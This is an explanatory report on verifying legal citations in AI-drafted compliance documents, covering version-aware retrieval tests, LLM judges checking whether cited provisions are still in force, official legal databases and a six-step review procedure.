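Software graded every answer without an LLM judge. A correct answer had to contain the article number and the right value. For the 2018 corporate tax rate, the software would convert French number formats, then check for "219" as a separate number and for a value within a small tolerance of 33.333.

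Success on this test depends almost entirely on giving the correct value, because 175 of the 209 questions already contain the article number and a model can repeat it. Models answering from memory almost never gave the correct value, yet they averaged 49.7% on a looser score that gives half credit for the article number and half for the value.

Cymbler and colleagues argue that an LLM judge would share the bias it is meant to detect. If the judge has also learned 25% as the corporate tax rate, it may accept 25% for 2018. This is a serious concern for a judge that relies on its training, but much less of one for a judge that compares each answer with a reference answer. The judge used by Prior and colleagues had reference answers. Its agreement with a legal expert was 0.696 on single-section questions about older law and 0.821 on those about recent amendments. The lower agreement on older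 law fits the argument, but it is still substantial. Stuhlmann and colleagues checked 306 answers about software by hand and estimated that their judge, which also had reference answers, was wrong about 2.5% of the answers it accepted and 5.5% of those it rejected.

Fixed patterns suit questions whose answer is a single number. They cannot grade reasoning. Because the software searches the whole answer for the correct value, a model that listed several rates could also pass as long as one of them was right.

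### Why the low scores are not error rates

Cymbler and colleagues chose questions that models would answer wrongly without the right version of the text. They asked the models every candidate question four times without documents, and dropped it if any model gave the correct value even once. They also dropped questions whose correct value still appears in the current text. The current text lacks the correct value for 208 of the 209 remaining questions.

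The 3.0% and 2.7% figures are therefore almost no evidence of how often models get French tax law wrong. A model that could recall most of the tax code would still score near zero on a test limited to what it could not recall. The score from memory is above zero because models' answers vary between runs. In the final test, at least one model produced the right value for 37 of the questions.

The Thai experiment did not select cases in this way, and most of its answers reached the same outcome with either text. The French test shows what happens when the answer depends on the version of the text, but it does not measure how often that is the case.

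### What the 98.3% shows

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the second and third rows of the results table. The questions, articles and instructions were the same in both, but changing the version of the articles raised the mean score from 2.7% to 99.1%. The models could read the old texts well when they had them. Requiring them to find the article as well lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

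Most of the questions name the article, so finding it was easier than it would often be in practice, where someone drafting a compliance document may not know which article applies. The Thai search software had to find sections from the facts of a case, and it found fewer than half of those the courts had relied on.

The limit of 8,000 characters also helped. Cymbler and colleagues raised it from 6,000 because the lower limit had cut off the answer in a few long articles, and they confirmed that the answer to every scored question was in the extract. A company cannot run that check when it does not yet know the answer.

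Outsiders cannot reproduce the 98.3% result because the retriever is proprietary. Two of the three authors work at Talia, a Paris company. The models' answers are public, so others can check the scoring, and the materials needed to repeat the other three conditions are public too.

The French test also could not show whether ordinary search would have found the right version in a complete archive, because the comparison collection held only current text. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested this on 355 dated versions of parts of five UK Acts, including the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. Ordinary search over all the versions led to correct answers on 21% to 26% of 547 questions, depending on the model, while their version-aware system reached 68% to 75%.

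About half of those questions are about which versions exist or what changed between them, which ordinary search is particularly unsuited to answering. The gap is probably smaller for questions about the law's content. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers, and no lawyer reviewed them, though the researchers found no wrong reference answers in a sample of 60.

Simple version labels may be enough for most questions. In a separate test on software documentation, Stuhlmann and colleagues compared a plain filter on stored version labels with a graph linking the versions. The filter scored 85.5% and the graph 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding a stored list of the changes between versions raised the score to 94.4%, almost entirely by improving answers to questions about what had changed. A similar list for tax law could help with questions that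 compare the law on different dates, which a search limited to one date cannot answer.

### Where a date filter is not enough

A date filter is reliable only if the dates in the collection are correct. In 2020, DILA, the government office that runs the Légifrance interface, described it as a test version. Its terms of use that year, *Conditions générales d'utilisation de l'API Légifrance*, did not guarantee that the data were correct, complete or up to date. Under those terms, only the signed PDFs of the French Official Journal are binding. Légifrance once displayed the wrong version of an article in a 2004 law on the digital economy. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, attributed the error partly to a deferred entry into force.

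Even with correct dates, the text in force on a given day may not govern what happened that day. According to CMS, the law originally set a rate of 31% on profits above €500,000 for all companies whose financial year opened in 2019. A law of 24 July 2019 restored the 33⅓% rate for large companies whose financial year had opened since 1 January. If the collection dates the new version from July, a search for the text in force on 1 January returns 31%, which is wrong for a large company.

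The same problem arises every year with personal income tax. According to the copy published by the research institute Ineris, the finance act of 30 December 2017 applied by default to tax on income from 2017. Income from January 2017 could therefore be taxed under wording that Parliament adopted eleven months later.

Software would need to store more than one date per version to handle such cases. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) argues that a legal search system should determine separately what the text was on a date, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to events on that date. The start and end dates in FiscalQA Pro can establish only the first two. The third often depends on transitional rules, which specify the version that covers events around a change.

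Courts can also change what a provision means while its text stays the same. The presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has had the same wording since 1988. As de Martim recounts, the country's courts ruled in 1991 that a convicted person could go to prison before the final appeal, reversed this in 2009, returned to the 1991 position in 2016 and went back to the 2009 position in 2019. A date filter would return the same sentence for all four years. FiscalQA Pro avoids such cases because its questions cover only numbers in the text. It also leaves out four questions about an amount that the government adjusts each year and publishes outside the tax code, although a company would need that amount too.

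Every scored question contains the date that determines the answer, but questions in practice often do not. "What rate do we pay on this profit?" has no date, and adding the date of the sale would be wrong. The rate depends on when the company's financial year began, so if that year ran from July 2018 to June 2019, profit from a sale in March 2019 falls under the 2018 rates. Software can assume today's date when a question has none, which suits most descriptions of current duties. For past events, someone has to work out which date matters and enter it before the search begins.

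## Automated reviewers that check whether a source is still in force

A date filter controls what a model reads while drafting, but the finished draft can still cite outdated law, for instance in a paragraph someone copied from last year's file. A company can use a second model, an LLM judge, to review the citations. The objection to LLM judges in the French test was that they may share the drafting model's outdated memory. An amendment record, a table showing which text replaced which and from what date, is meant to compensate for this.

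Suppose a draft from December 2026 cites Article 10(5) of the AI Act. Software looks up the provision in the record and passes the result and the relevant texts to the judge. If a row shows that Article 4a replaced Article 10(5) on 27 July 2026, the judge should reject the citation. If that row is missing, the judge receives a result that lists Article 10(5) as in force.

### A test on Internet standards

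In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used RFCs, the numbered documents that specify how the Internet works, to test how judges handle such gaps. The publisher's index records when one RFC replaces another or updates only part of it, so the right answers did not depend on the researchers' judgment.

The researchers drew 48 replacements, each consisting of an old document and a successor that is still current. Every test question asks which document specifies a topic on a given date, and the judge reviews an answer that cites one document. Each replacement produced three answers, and the researchers added a fourth, the decoy, from a different pair of documents.

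| Item | What the answer cites | Example | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The replaced document, after its replacement | RFC 6312 in October 2026 | No |
| Control | The successor, on the same date | RFC 6342 in October 2026 | Yes |
| Date control | The replaced document, before its replacement | RFC 6312 in July 2011 | Yes |
| Decoy | An older document that a newer one updates but does not replace | RFC 2710, which RFC 9777 updates | Yes |

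A judge that rejected every old document would catch all 48 faults and get a perfect score on a test that counted only catches. One model in the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, nearly did this, catching 42 of the 48 faults but also rejecting 43 of the 48 date controls, which are the same answers with an earlier date. The decoys expose a different shortcut, which is to reject any document that has a newer one on the same subject.

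Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge objected because the cited document had been replaced. On the controls, three of the four judges in the main test objected to about two in five answers, but never because the cited document was out of date. Counting every objection would have made these judges look much worse at checking dates than they are.

### Results with a correct record and with gaps

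The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. When they were also given a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and the open-weight Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A lookup in the same record, with no language model, also catches all 48. The record also reduced false alarms. The judges wrongly rejected between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys when they had only the texts, but with the correct record Claude rejected 4 and the others none.

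The researchers then deleted half the rows at random. A lookup would catch none of the 24 faults this affected. The table shows how many each judge caught, depending on how the software presented the incomplete record.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
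| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the "in force" line than with no record, and none caught a fault with the line that it had missed when given only the texts. In 75 of the 77 misses, the reply contained no objection of any kind, so a reader would have had no reason to look further.

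Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" hardly helped, although the new wording is true. The judges had some reason to rely on the record, since their instructions did not suggest that it had gaps. When the researchers added a reply option for a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults. The other judges used it on three or fewer, so the lack of this option does not explain why they failed to report faults.

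The experiment is small, but the drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance. It recurred when the researchers deleted a second random set of rows, half of which were also in the first. Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. Differences between the judges are less certain, because they varied with the rows deleted. An AI assistant from Claude's developer wrote the test software and analysed the replies, but the publisher's index determined which citations were wrong.

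### What the warnings cost

With the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught about as many faults as they had from the texts alone, though Claude had lost only eight and its recovery was not statistically significant. Their false alarms also returned, with rejected decoys rising from 0 to 8 of 48 for GPT-5.5, from 0 to 6 for Gemini and from 4 to 7 for Claude, even though the record was correct for every decoy. The judges seem to have largely stopped using the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

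Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found a similar trade-off with US case citations. When told to verify that the cited page supports the claim, a model caught more errors but also rejected more correct citations.

A company could avoid the problem by keeping the two checks apart, with software doing the lookup and the judge seeing only the texts. Shah and colleagues did not test this combination, but their counts show what it would have caught with half the rows missing. The lookup finds the 24 faults still in the record, and the judge adds those it finds from the texts:

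| Judge | Judge given the record as "in force" | Judge given the record with a warning | Separate lookup and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 of 48 | 29 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

Separate checks would work about as well as the warning for three judges and better than the warning for Gemma. The judges would still wrongly reject 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys.

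That many false alarms may be acceptable. Suppose a file cites 100 documents, of which 5 have been replaced and 40 updated in part. If GPT-5.5 performed as it did when given only the texts, it would correctly flag about 5 replaced documents and wrongly flag about 7 updated ones. Someone would then have to look up about 12 documents to find about 5 errors, instead of looking up all 100.

### Building a record from amending acts

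The RFC publisher maintains an exact record, but many legislatures do not. An amending act typically contains instructions, such as "replace '3,000' with '5,000'", and someone has to apply them to the old text to get a consolidated version. In France, the government office DILA does this by hand, according to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023).

Official consolidation can be slow. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) found that Germany's official website had not updated its text of a telecommunications privacy law more than 14 months after a change took effect. The paper also describes a court error that did not involve AI. In October 2019, a German administrative court barred evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of noise, relying on limits that a revised regulation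 had replaced two years earlier. The new limits were five decibels higher.

The same study tested whether language models could do the consolidation. GPT-4.1 extracted the amendments and their dates from PDFs of the German law gazette, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them to the old sections. The researchers compared the results with the official consolidated text, ignoring differences in spacing. They tested 908 single amendments and 117 chains, in which the model applied an average of 2.79 amendments in sequence.

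| Statute | Exact after one amendment | Exact after a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 75.9% | 28.7% |
| Civil Code | 59.3% | 55.6% (only 9 chains) |
| Commercial Code | 52.8% | 27.0% |
| Income Tax Act | 30.2% | 2.4% |
| All four | 50.3% | 20.5% |

Chains do worse because an error in one step stays in the text that the next step starts from. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a correct text after *n* steps is:

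*chance of a correct text* = *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.503 and *n* = 2.79, this gives about 15%, not far from the observed 20.5%. Better models raise *p*, but long chains remain risky. Article 81 of the French tax code has 94 versions, so rebuilding the latest one from the first would take 93 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct result would be 39%, or somewhat higher if later amendments overwrote earlier mistakes.

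A legal expert graded 100 of the inexact texts and found that 48 changed the law materially, for example by altering a threshold or turning "may" into "must". If that share holds for single amendments, about a quarter of the consolidated sections would have misstated the law materially. Automatic similarity scores did not reveal these errors. The average score for meaning was 0.98 out of 1 after single amendments and 0.97 after chains of amendments, because most of each section was unchanged.

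Current models can probably do better than these figures suggest. GPT-4.1-mini was small even by 2025 standards, and Prior and colleagues attribute part of the failure, especially on the Income Tax Act, to errors in extracting text from the PDFs. They cite a 2008 system that consolidated Japanese statutes with 99.47% accuracy using sixteen fixed text patterns and well-structured files. A similar approach to Greek PDFs reached only 37.1% before manual corrections.

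An amendment record lists only which provision changed, how and when, so it needs less than a full consolidated text. The 50% and 21% are therefore not error rates for a home-made record. But anyone building one from gazettes still has to extract the same instructions, match them to the right provisions and find the right dates. Dates are a particular problem when an amendment applies retroactively. The German study left out five gazette documents because daily copies of the official website do not show backdated changes.

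Shah and colleagues built such a record for an earlier version of their test, on rules for rooftop solar power in India. An AI system read 111 documents and extracted 186 links between old and new clauses. People checked a random sample of 34 links and confirmed 25. Of the other nine, four gave the wrong type of change and five described a change that had not happened. The record also had no link for 3 of the 14 replaced clauses in the test. Such errors and gaps can lead an automated reviewer to reject current law as well as accept old law.

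### From standards to legislation

The RFC test covers only the replacement of whole documents. When a newer RFC updates part of an older one, a citation to the older one still counts as correct. Legislatures mostly change laws by amending parts of them. The AI Act remained in force after the 2026 amendment, so a reviewer that relied on a record of whole acts would correctly treat it as current but miss a draft that quotes the old wording of Article 4.

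A single deletion can be even harder to spot. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared the 2012 and 2022 versions of a schedule to the UK's Localism Act 2011. Only one subparagraph had been deleted, which changed 4 of 351 lines. A record would need a row for that subparagraph to help anyone who cites it.

A judge that used section-by-section records of changes to reject every amended section would raise many false alarms, because many amendments change only the wording, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues found in Thailand. The judge needs both versions of the text to decide whether a change matters.

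The judges may also find it harder to tell from the texts that a law has been replaced than that an RFC has. A new RFC usually repeats much of its predecessor's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have relied on this resemblance. Claude caught 30 of the 33 faults where the titles were nearly identical and 7 of the 15 where they differed. Gemma caught 29 and 2 of them, respectively. A judge would probably do better with two consolidated versions of the same section, which look alike, than with an amending act that consists of instructions and looks nothing like the law it changes.

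In the main test, the judge was also always given the successor text. In practice, if nobody has loaded an amendment into the system, the judge will have neither the row in the record nor the new text. In the pilot, Gemini caught 22 of 24 faults when it saw both documents but only 11 when it saw just the citation.

The Indian study gives some evidence that automated reviewers also follow an incomplete record when they check legal rules. Six models reviewed citations to replaced clauses after the researchers had deleted those clauses' links from the record. Four models caught fewer of these citations with the record than with the texts alone, one caught about as many, and one caught none either way. The evidence is weak because each result rests on only six to nine clauses. The study's answer key had also failed its quality checks, with human reviewers reaching a different outcome on 18 of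 60 candidate cases.

Gaps in a real record are also unlikely to be random. Recent amendments are the most likely to be missing, and models recall those same changes least reliably. A company testing its own reviewer should therefore delete the newest rows from a copy of its record, along with the new texts, and count how many outdated citations the reviewer still catches.

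## Checking citations before a document is filed

An automated reviewer can miss a superseded provision when its record has a gap, so a company needs several checks that fail in different ways. The following order works for most compliance documents:

1. List every legal reference in the document.
2. Confirm in the official source that each provision exists.
3. Fix the as-of date for each reference and fetch the version in force on that date.
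4. Compare every quotation with that version, character by character.
5. Have a qualified person confirm that the provision supports the sentence.
6. Repeat the version check on the day of filing.

The list should identify each reference down to the paragraph or point and record the sentence that relies on it. A text search for "Article" or "section" finds most references but misses phrases like "the same paragraph", as well as deadlines and fines that the author gave without a citation. A model can help find these, but it may overlook some. Liu and colleagues found that about three in ten of the errors their GPT-5 citation checker missed were due to reliability failures, such as stopping before it had checked every citation.

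One document can have several as-of dates. It might describe an incident from 2025, the company's present duties and a product planned for 2028, and each part needs the version of the law that applies on its date.

Ordinary software can do the quotation check without a language model by comparing the two strings of text exactly. The software should ignore only line breaks and the style of quotation marks, since a single missing word reversed a definition in the German AI Act. A paraphrase has no exact wording to compare, so only the qualified reader can check it.

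### Official sources and their limits

For EU law, the quickest way to tell a draft from an adopted act is the CELEX number, an identifier that EUR-Lex gives to most documents. The first character shows the type of document. In EUR-Lex's scheme, 3 stands for legislation and 5 for preparatory documents such as proposals, while consolidated texts start with 0. Under these rules, the AI Act's documents have the following numbers:

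| Document | CELEX number |
|---|---|
| The Commission's 2021 proposal | 52021PC0206 |
| The AI Act as published in 2024 | 32024R1689 |
| Its first corrigendum | 32024R1689R(01) |
| The 2026 amending act | 32026R1744 |
| A consolidated version dated 27 July 2026 | 02024R1689-20260727 |

A company can keep proposals out of a collection by having its software reject any source whose number starts with 5, but this check cannot detect draft wording that a model recalls from memory. A corrigendum may affect only some language versions, so the reviewer should look for corrections to the one the document quotes.

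Each consolidated text on EUR-Lex opens with a list of the acts it includes, and tags in the text show which act each part comes from. A reviewer should check that the latest amendment and corrigendum are on the list. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes a 29 June 2023 consolidated version of the EU's Machinery Regulation that lacked the latest amendments and corrections.

The ChronoLégi feature on France's Légifrance site shows how an article's wording has changed and compares versions paragraph by paragraph, according to DILA's *Légifrance modernisé* (2021). Software developers have to choose the right request to the site's data interface, because one returns only an article's current version while another returns its full history, as Cymbler and colleagues explain. As in the EU, the consolidated text has no legal force in litigation, according to the government reply published by the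 Assemblée nationale.

In the UK, the editors of legislation.gov.uk aim to update the text within three months of an amendment taking effect, and usually do so much faster. Until then, a box at the top of the page lists the outstanding changes. But according to legislation.gov.uk's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the editors typically need four to eight weeks to add the effects of a new law to that list. An amendment already in force may therefore be missing from both the text and the list for a few weeks.

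The warning also disappears when a reader selects a past date. According to a note on the 2016 view of the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981*, readers must return to the latest version to see changes the editors have not yet made. The UK site's copies of EU laws have not followed EU amendments since the end of 2020. A reviewer at a company that sells in both markets may therefore look up an EU regulation there and find a text that applies only in the UK.

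The US government's eCFR is a web version of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains federal agencies' general rules. It is not an official legal edition, and eCFR's *What is the legal status of this publication?* advises users to verify their results against the official edition, the daily Federal Register and a list of affected sections. Readers can view the regulations as they stood on dates back to January 2017, according to eCFR's *Reader Aids*. They can also compare any two dates with the changes marked, according to GW Law Library.

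The eCFR editors add most amendments within about two business days of their taking effect. Some of the other gaps matter more for compliance documents:

- The site leaves out temporary rules that will be in effect for less than a year.
- It does not link to notices that change only a compliance date, so a company could read the correct text and still miss a postponed deadline.
- When parts of a new rule take effect at different times, the site may show the later parts early, with the true date in a note at the end of the section.

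The editors also make mistakes. The eCFR corrections page lists when each error appeared and when staff fixed it, so a reviewer can check whether the text was wrong on the day someone copied it.

On the day of filing, the reviewer should check the consolidated text again and search the official gazette for new acts that mention the cited law. The consolidated text may not yet include a change that took effect that week. US agencies also sometimes correct, delay or withdraw an amendment before it takes effect, so the eCFR editors advise checking again the day after the scheduled date.

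### Citators and automated checkers

Commercial citators are databases that show how later court decisions and legislation have affected a legal authority. The best known are Shepard's, from Lexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. For UK legislation, Westlaw marks provisions as in force or partially in force, according to the library guide *How do I tell if legislation is still in force?* When a provision is marked "partially in force", the reviewer needs to check each subsection, since some may not have taken effect yet and others may no longer be in force.

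Citators can differ widely in what they find. Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports a comparison in which Westlaw returned 28 results and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. A citation can also be wrong even when its link works. UNC Law Library found that both databases had occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same reference number.

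Some newer products check whole documents for AI-made errors. One is Charlotin's PelAIkan, which found invented material in the *Mendez* brief. Its free version covers three documents a month, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin's description of the tool gives no accuracy rate, and one success does not show how many errors it misses. Clearbrief, one of several competing products described in the ABA Journal, checks citations to cases and to the evidence in a lawsuit, so it does little for a document that cites mostly legislation.

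Liu and colleagues published accuracy figures for the checkers they tested. They took excerpts from US appeal briefs, inserted errors into half of them and added 300 case summaries written by language models. The checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. The table compares GPT-5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
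|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed cases found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors found, including wrong page numbers | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flagged passages that were wrong | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 missed fewer errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In a document with fewer errors, an even larger share of the warnings would be false.

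Missing sources explain some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%, while Claude Code flagged about 11% because it often searched for the case by its content instead. CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a perfect score on this test would not show that a checker can detect outdated law.

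Models can also help with the fifth step, but they too often accept claims that the source does not support. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about recent New York decisions. The models were given the full text of the decisions and had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. They wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the unaddressed ones. The error rate on unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

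Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. In some, the models had relied on legal knowledge from their training instead of the decision. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision gave only the statute number, and most of the models filled in its meaning. A lawyer might reasonably accept that claim, so the test is sometimes stricter than legal practice. But doing the same in a compliance document would be harmful, because a model relying on the old Article 4 of the AI Act could approve a sentence that the current text no longer supports.

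Only eight claims misled all seven models, so asking several models and having a person review their disagreements could catch more errors. This works less well if the models have the same outdated information.

### Which check catches which error

The table is for a reviewer who has the correct version of the law for the right date. "Reader" means the qualified person in step 5.

| Error | Provision exists? | Version in force | Quotation comparison | Reader |
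|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented provision | Catches it | Finds nothing to fetch | Has nothing to compare | Rarely needed |
| Renumbered provision | Misses it if the old number is in use again | Fetches an unrelated text without a warning | Catches it if the sentence has a quotation | Catches it |
| Draft wording under the right number | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if quoted | Catches a paraphrase |
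| Repealed provision | Misses it if the source keeps old texts | Catches it | May pass against an old copy | Catches it if the status is visible |
| Amended provision | Misses it | Shows that the text has changed | Catches an old quotation | Catches an old paraphrase |
| Misstated provision | Misses it | Misses it | Catches only misquotations | Catches it |
| Right article, wrong paragraph | Misses it if the paragraph exists | Misses it | Catches it if quoted | Catches it |
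| Law changed after the review | Misses it | Misses it until someone repeats the check | Misses it until someone repeats the check | Misses it |

The reader can catch almost every error in the table, but only by reading the text fetched in step 3. A specialist who relies on memory may miss a change in the law because they know the old version best. A reader who sees only the document and a list of green ticks is in much the same position as the officials who tested the links in Deloitte's footnotes.

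None of the checks finds a duty that the document leaves out. If a model drafts a file for a high-risk system and never mentions the plan for monitoring it after sale, every reference in the file can still be correct. To find the omission, someone has to go through the duties in the law and check where the document deals with each one.

Published advice often omits checking which version of a statute applies. After Florida changed its court rules, Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) listed six safeguards for lawyers. They include confirming that authorities exist, reading the cases and verifying quotations, but not checking the version. The list suits the errors in court decisions better than those in compliance documents.

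### One sentence through the procedure

Suppose a company bought a customer service chatbot from a supplier and plans to file a transparency notice on 15 December 2026. A model has drafted this sentence: "Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, we must tell customers that they are talking to an AI system 'unless this is obvious from the circumstances and the context of use'."

The reviewer lists one reference and one quotation, with the filing date as the as-of date. The sentence passes the second step because Article 52(1) exists in the Official Journal, and the third because the article is in force. But the text the reviewer fetches requires developers of general-purpose models to notify the Commission when a model meets a condition for systemic risk.

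The comparison in step 4 fails because the quoted words are not in Article 52(1). A search of the whole Act finds a similar but differently worded passage in Article 50(1), which refers to what would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The words in the draft come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the binding text. A reviewer who corrected only the article number would leave a false quotation in the notice. If the sentence had not included a quotation, it would have passed every automated step.

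The qualified reader then finds an error that no text comparison could reveal. Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This company is a deployer, so the duty belongs to its supplier. A correct sentence would be: "Our supplier must design the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Article 50(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as in force on 15 December 2026)." The company can still promise to display a notice itself, but it should not present this as its duty under Article 50(1).

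On the morning of 15 December, someone checks for new amendments and corrigenda. This check would have mattered for a notice drafted in June 2026 that gave the original deadline for marking AI-generated content under Article 50(2), because the July amendment postponed that deadline for systems already on the market.

### The chance of an error in forty references

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole document. If each of *n* references has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then:

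*chance of at least one error* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If a document has 40 references and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With an error rate of 10%, it is 98.5%.

| Error rate per reference | 10 references | 40 references | 100 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,600 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
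| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

The first row is the rate at which the five best models in the Thai test invented sections. The last row is close to GPT-5.4's rate of wrong or nonexistent citations in the Colombian test. Neither rate was measured on compliance documents, but the gap between the rows shows why a company that considers only invented provisions will underestimate its risk.

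If a draft has an error rate of 10% and a check removes nine out of ten errors, the rate falls to 1%. By the same formula, the document still has a one-in-three chance of containing an error. A second check that also removes nine out of ten would lower that chance to about 4%, but only if it does not miss the same errors as the first.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification because errors in a document often have a common cause. A model that drafts from an outdated copy of a law may get every amended provision wrong, and a model that recalls the AI Act's draft numbering may use it throughout. Suppose one file in a hundred has all 40 references wrong and the other 99 have no errors. The error rate is still 1%, but only 1% of the files contain an error. If the same 40 errors were spread across 40 files, 40% of the files would contain one. With an average error rate of 1%, the share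 of files containing an error therefore lies between 1% and 40%.

Because errors cluster, a reviewer who finds a wrong citation should look for the cause before correcting it. For example, one article number taken from a draft of the law makes it more likely that the others are wrong too.

### Duties to verify

Courts have begun to write citation checks into their rules. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended the state's rule on signatures through decision No. SC2026-0673. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing in the state represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people who file without a lawyer. After giving the signer notice and a hearing, a court can impose sanctions that range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

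The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. Several local courts in Florida had required people to disclose their use of AI, but on the same day the Supreme Court of Florida barred such local requirements in favour of the new statewide rule. This makes sense for accuracy, because a false citation does the same damage whoever wrote it, and a judge can't tell from a disclosure whether anyone checked the citations.

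Under the rule, signers vouch only to the best of their knowledge that a document has "good grounds", but the new sentence on authorities has no such qualification. An invented statute clearly violates the new sentence. A correct quotation from a repealed section is harder to classify, because the section exists in the records and the citation may be accurate. The older "good grounds" requirement would probably cover that case better.

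New York's Part 161 rule requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, according to the NY Daily Record (2026). They must also ensure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities.

These rules do not apply to a compliance document that a company sends to a regulator. Article 99(5) of the AI Act is broader and allows fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The article does not require anyone to check citations in advance, and it is unclear whether an authority would treat a wrong article number as incorrect information. An authority is more likely to fine a company for a false statement about which duties it has met.

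### Whether the checks are worth the cost

Checking every citation may use up the time that the model saved. At ten minutes each, 40 references take almost seven hours to check. For a short document with only a few references, a specialist might finish sooner by writing it from the official text.

Software can do much of this work without a specialist. It can look up provisions, fetch dated versions, compare quotations and repeat the version check. If that reduces the specialist's share to four minutes per reference, the review takes under three hours. These times are illustrative. A company that files similar documents saves more time, because it can store each provision with its version and reuse it until the law changes, though the specialist still has to compare each new sentence with the stored text.

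Legislation is also cheaper to access than case law. Liu and colleagues cite charges of up to $100 per query for commercial databases of US decisions, while the official sites for EU, French, UK and US federal rules are free. A company that cannot read everything closely should at least run the automated steps on every reference and have the specialist check references to provisions that set a duty, a deadline, an amount or a responsible authority.

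A human draft needs most of these checks too, so using AI adds only part of the checking work. Skipping that work can be expensive. Deloitte, for example, had to refund part of its fee.

The evidence for the procedure comes from tests of its parts, such as version-filtered retrieval and citation checkers. None of these tests measured how many errors remain in a finished document after a team completes all six steps. The full procedure may work less well than its parts because people may skip a step under deadline pressure or read less carefully after a citation passes the software check. The Delaware lawyer whom a court sanctioned in November 2026 worked at a firm that already had a review policy.

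A company can test its checking procedure by planting errors in an old file. It could insert ten mistakes, such as an article number from a draft of the law, an outdated deadline and a quotation with one word missing, and give the file to reviewers without telling them where the mistakes are. Some of the errors should involve recent amendments, and the company should count false alarms as well as catches. If the reviewers find all the invented articles but miss the outdated deadline, the version check needs work.
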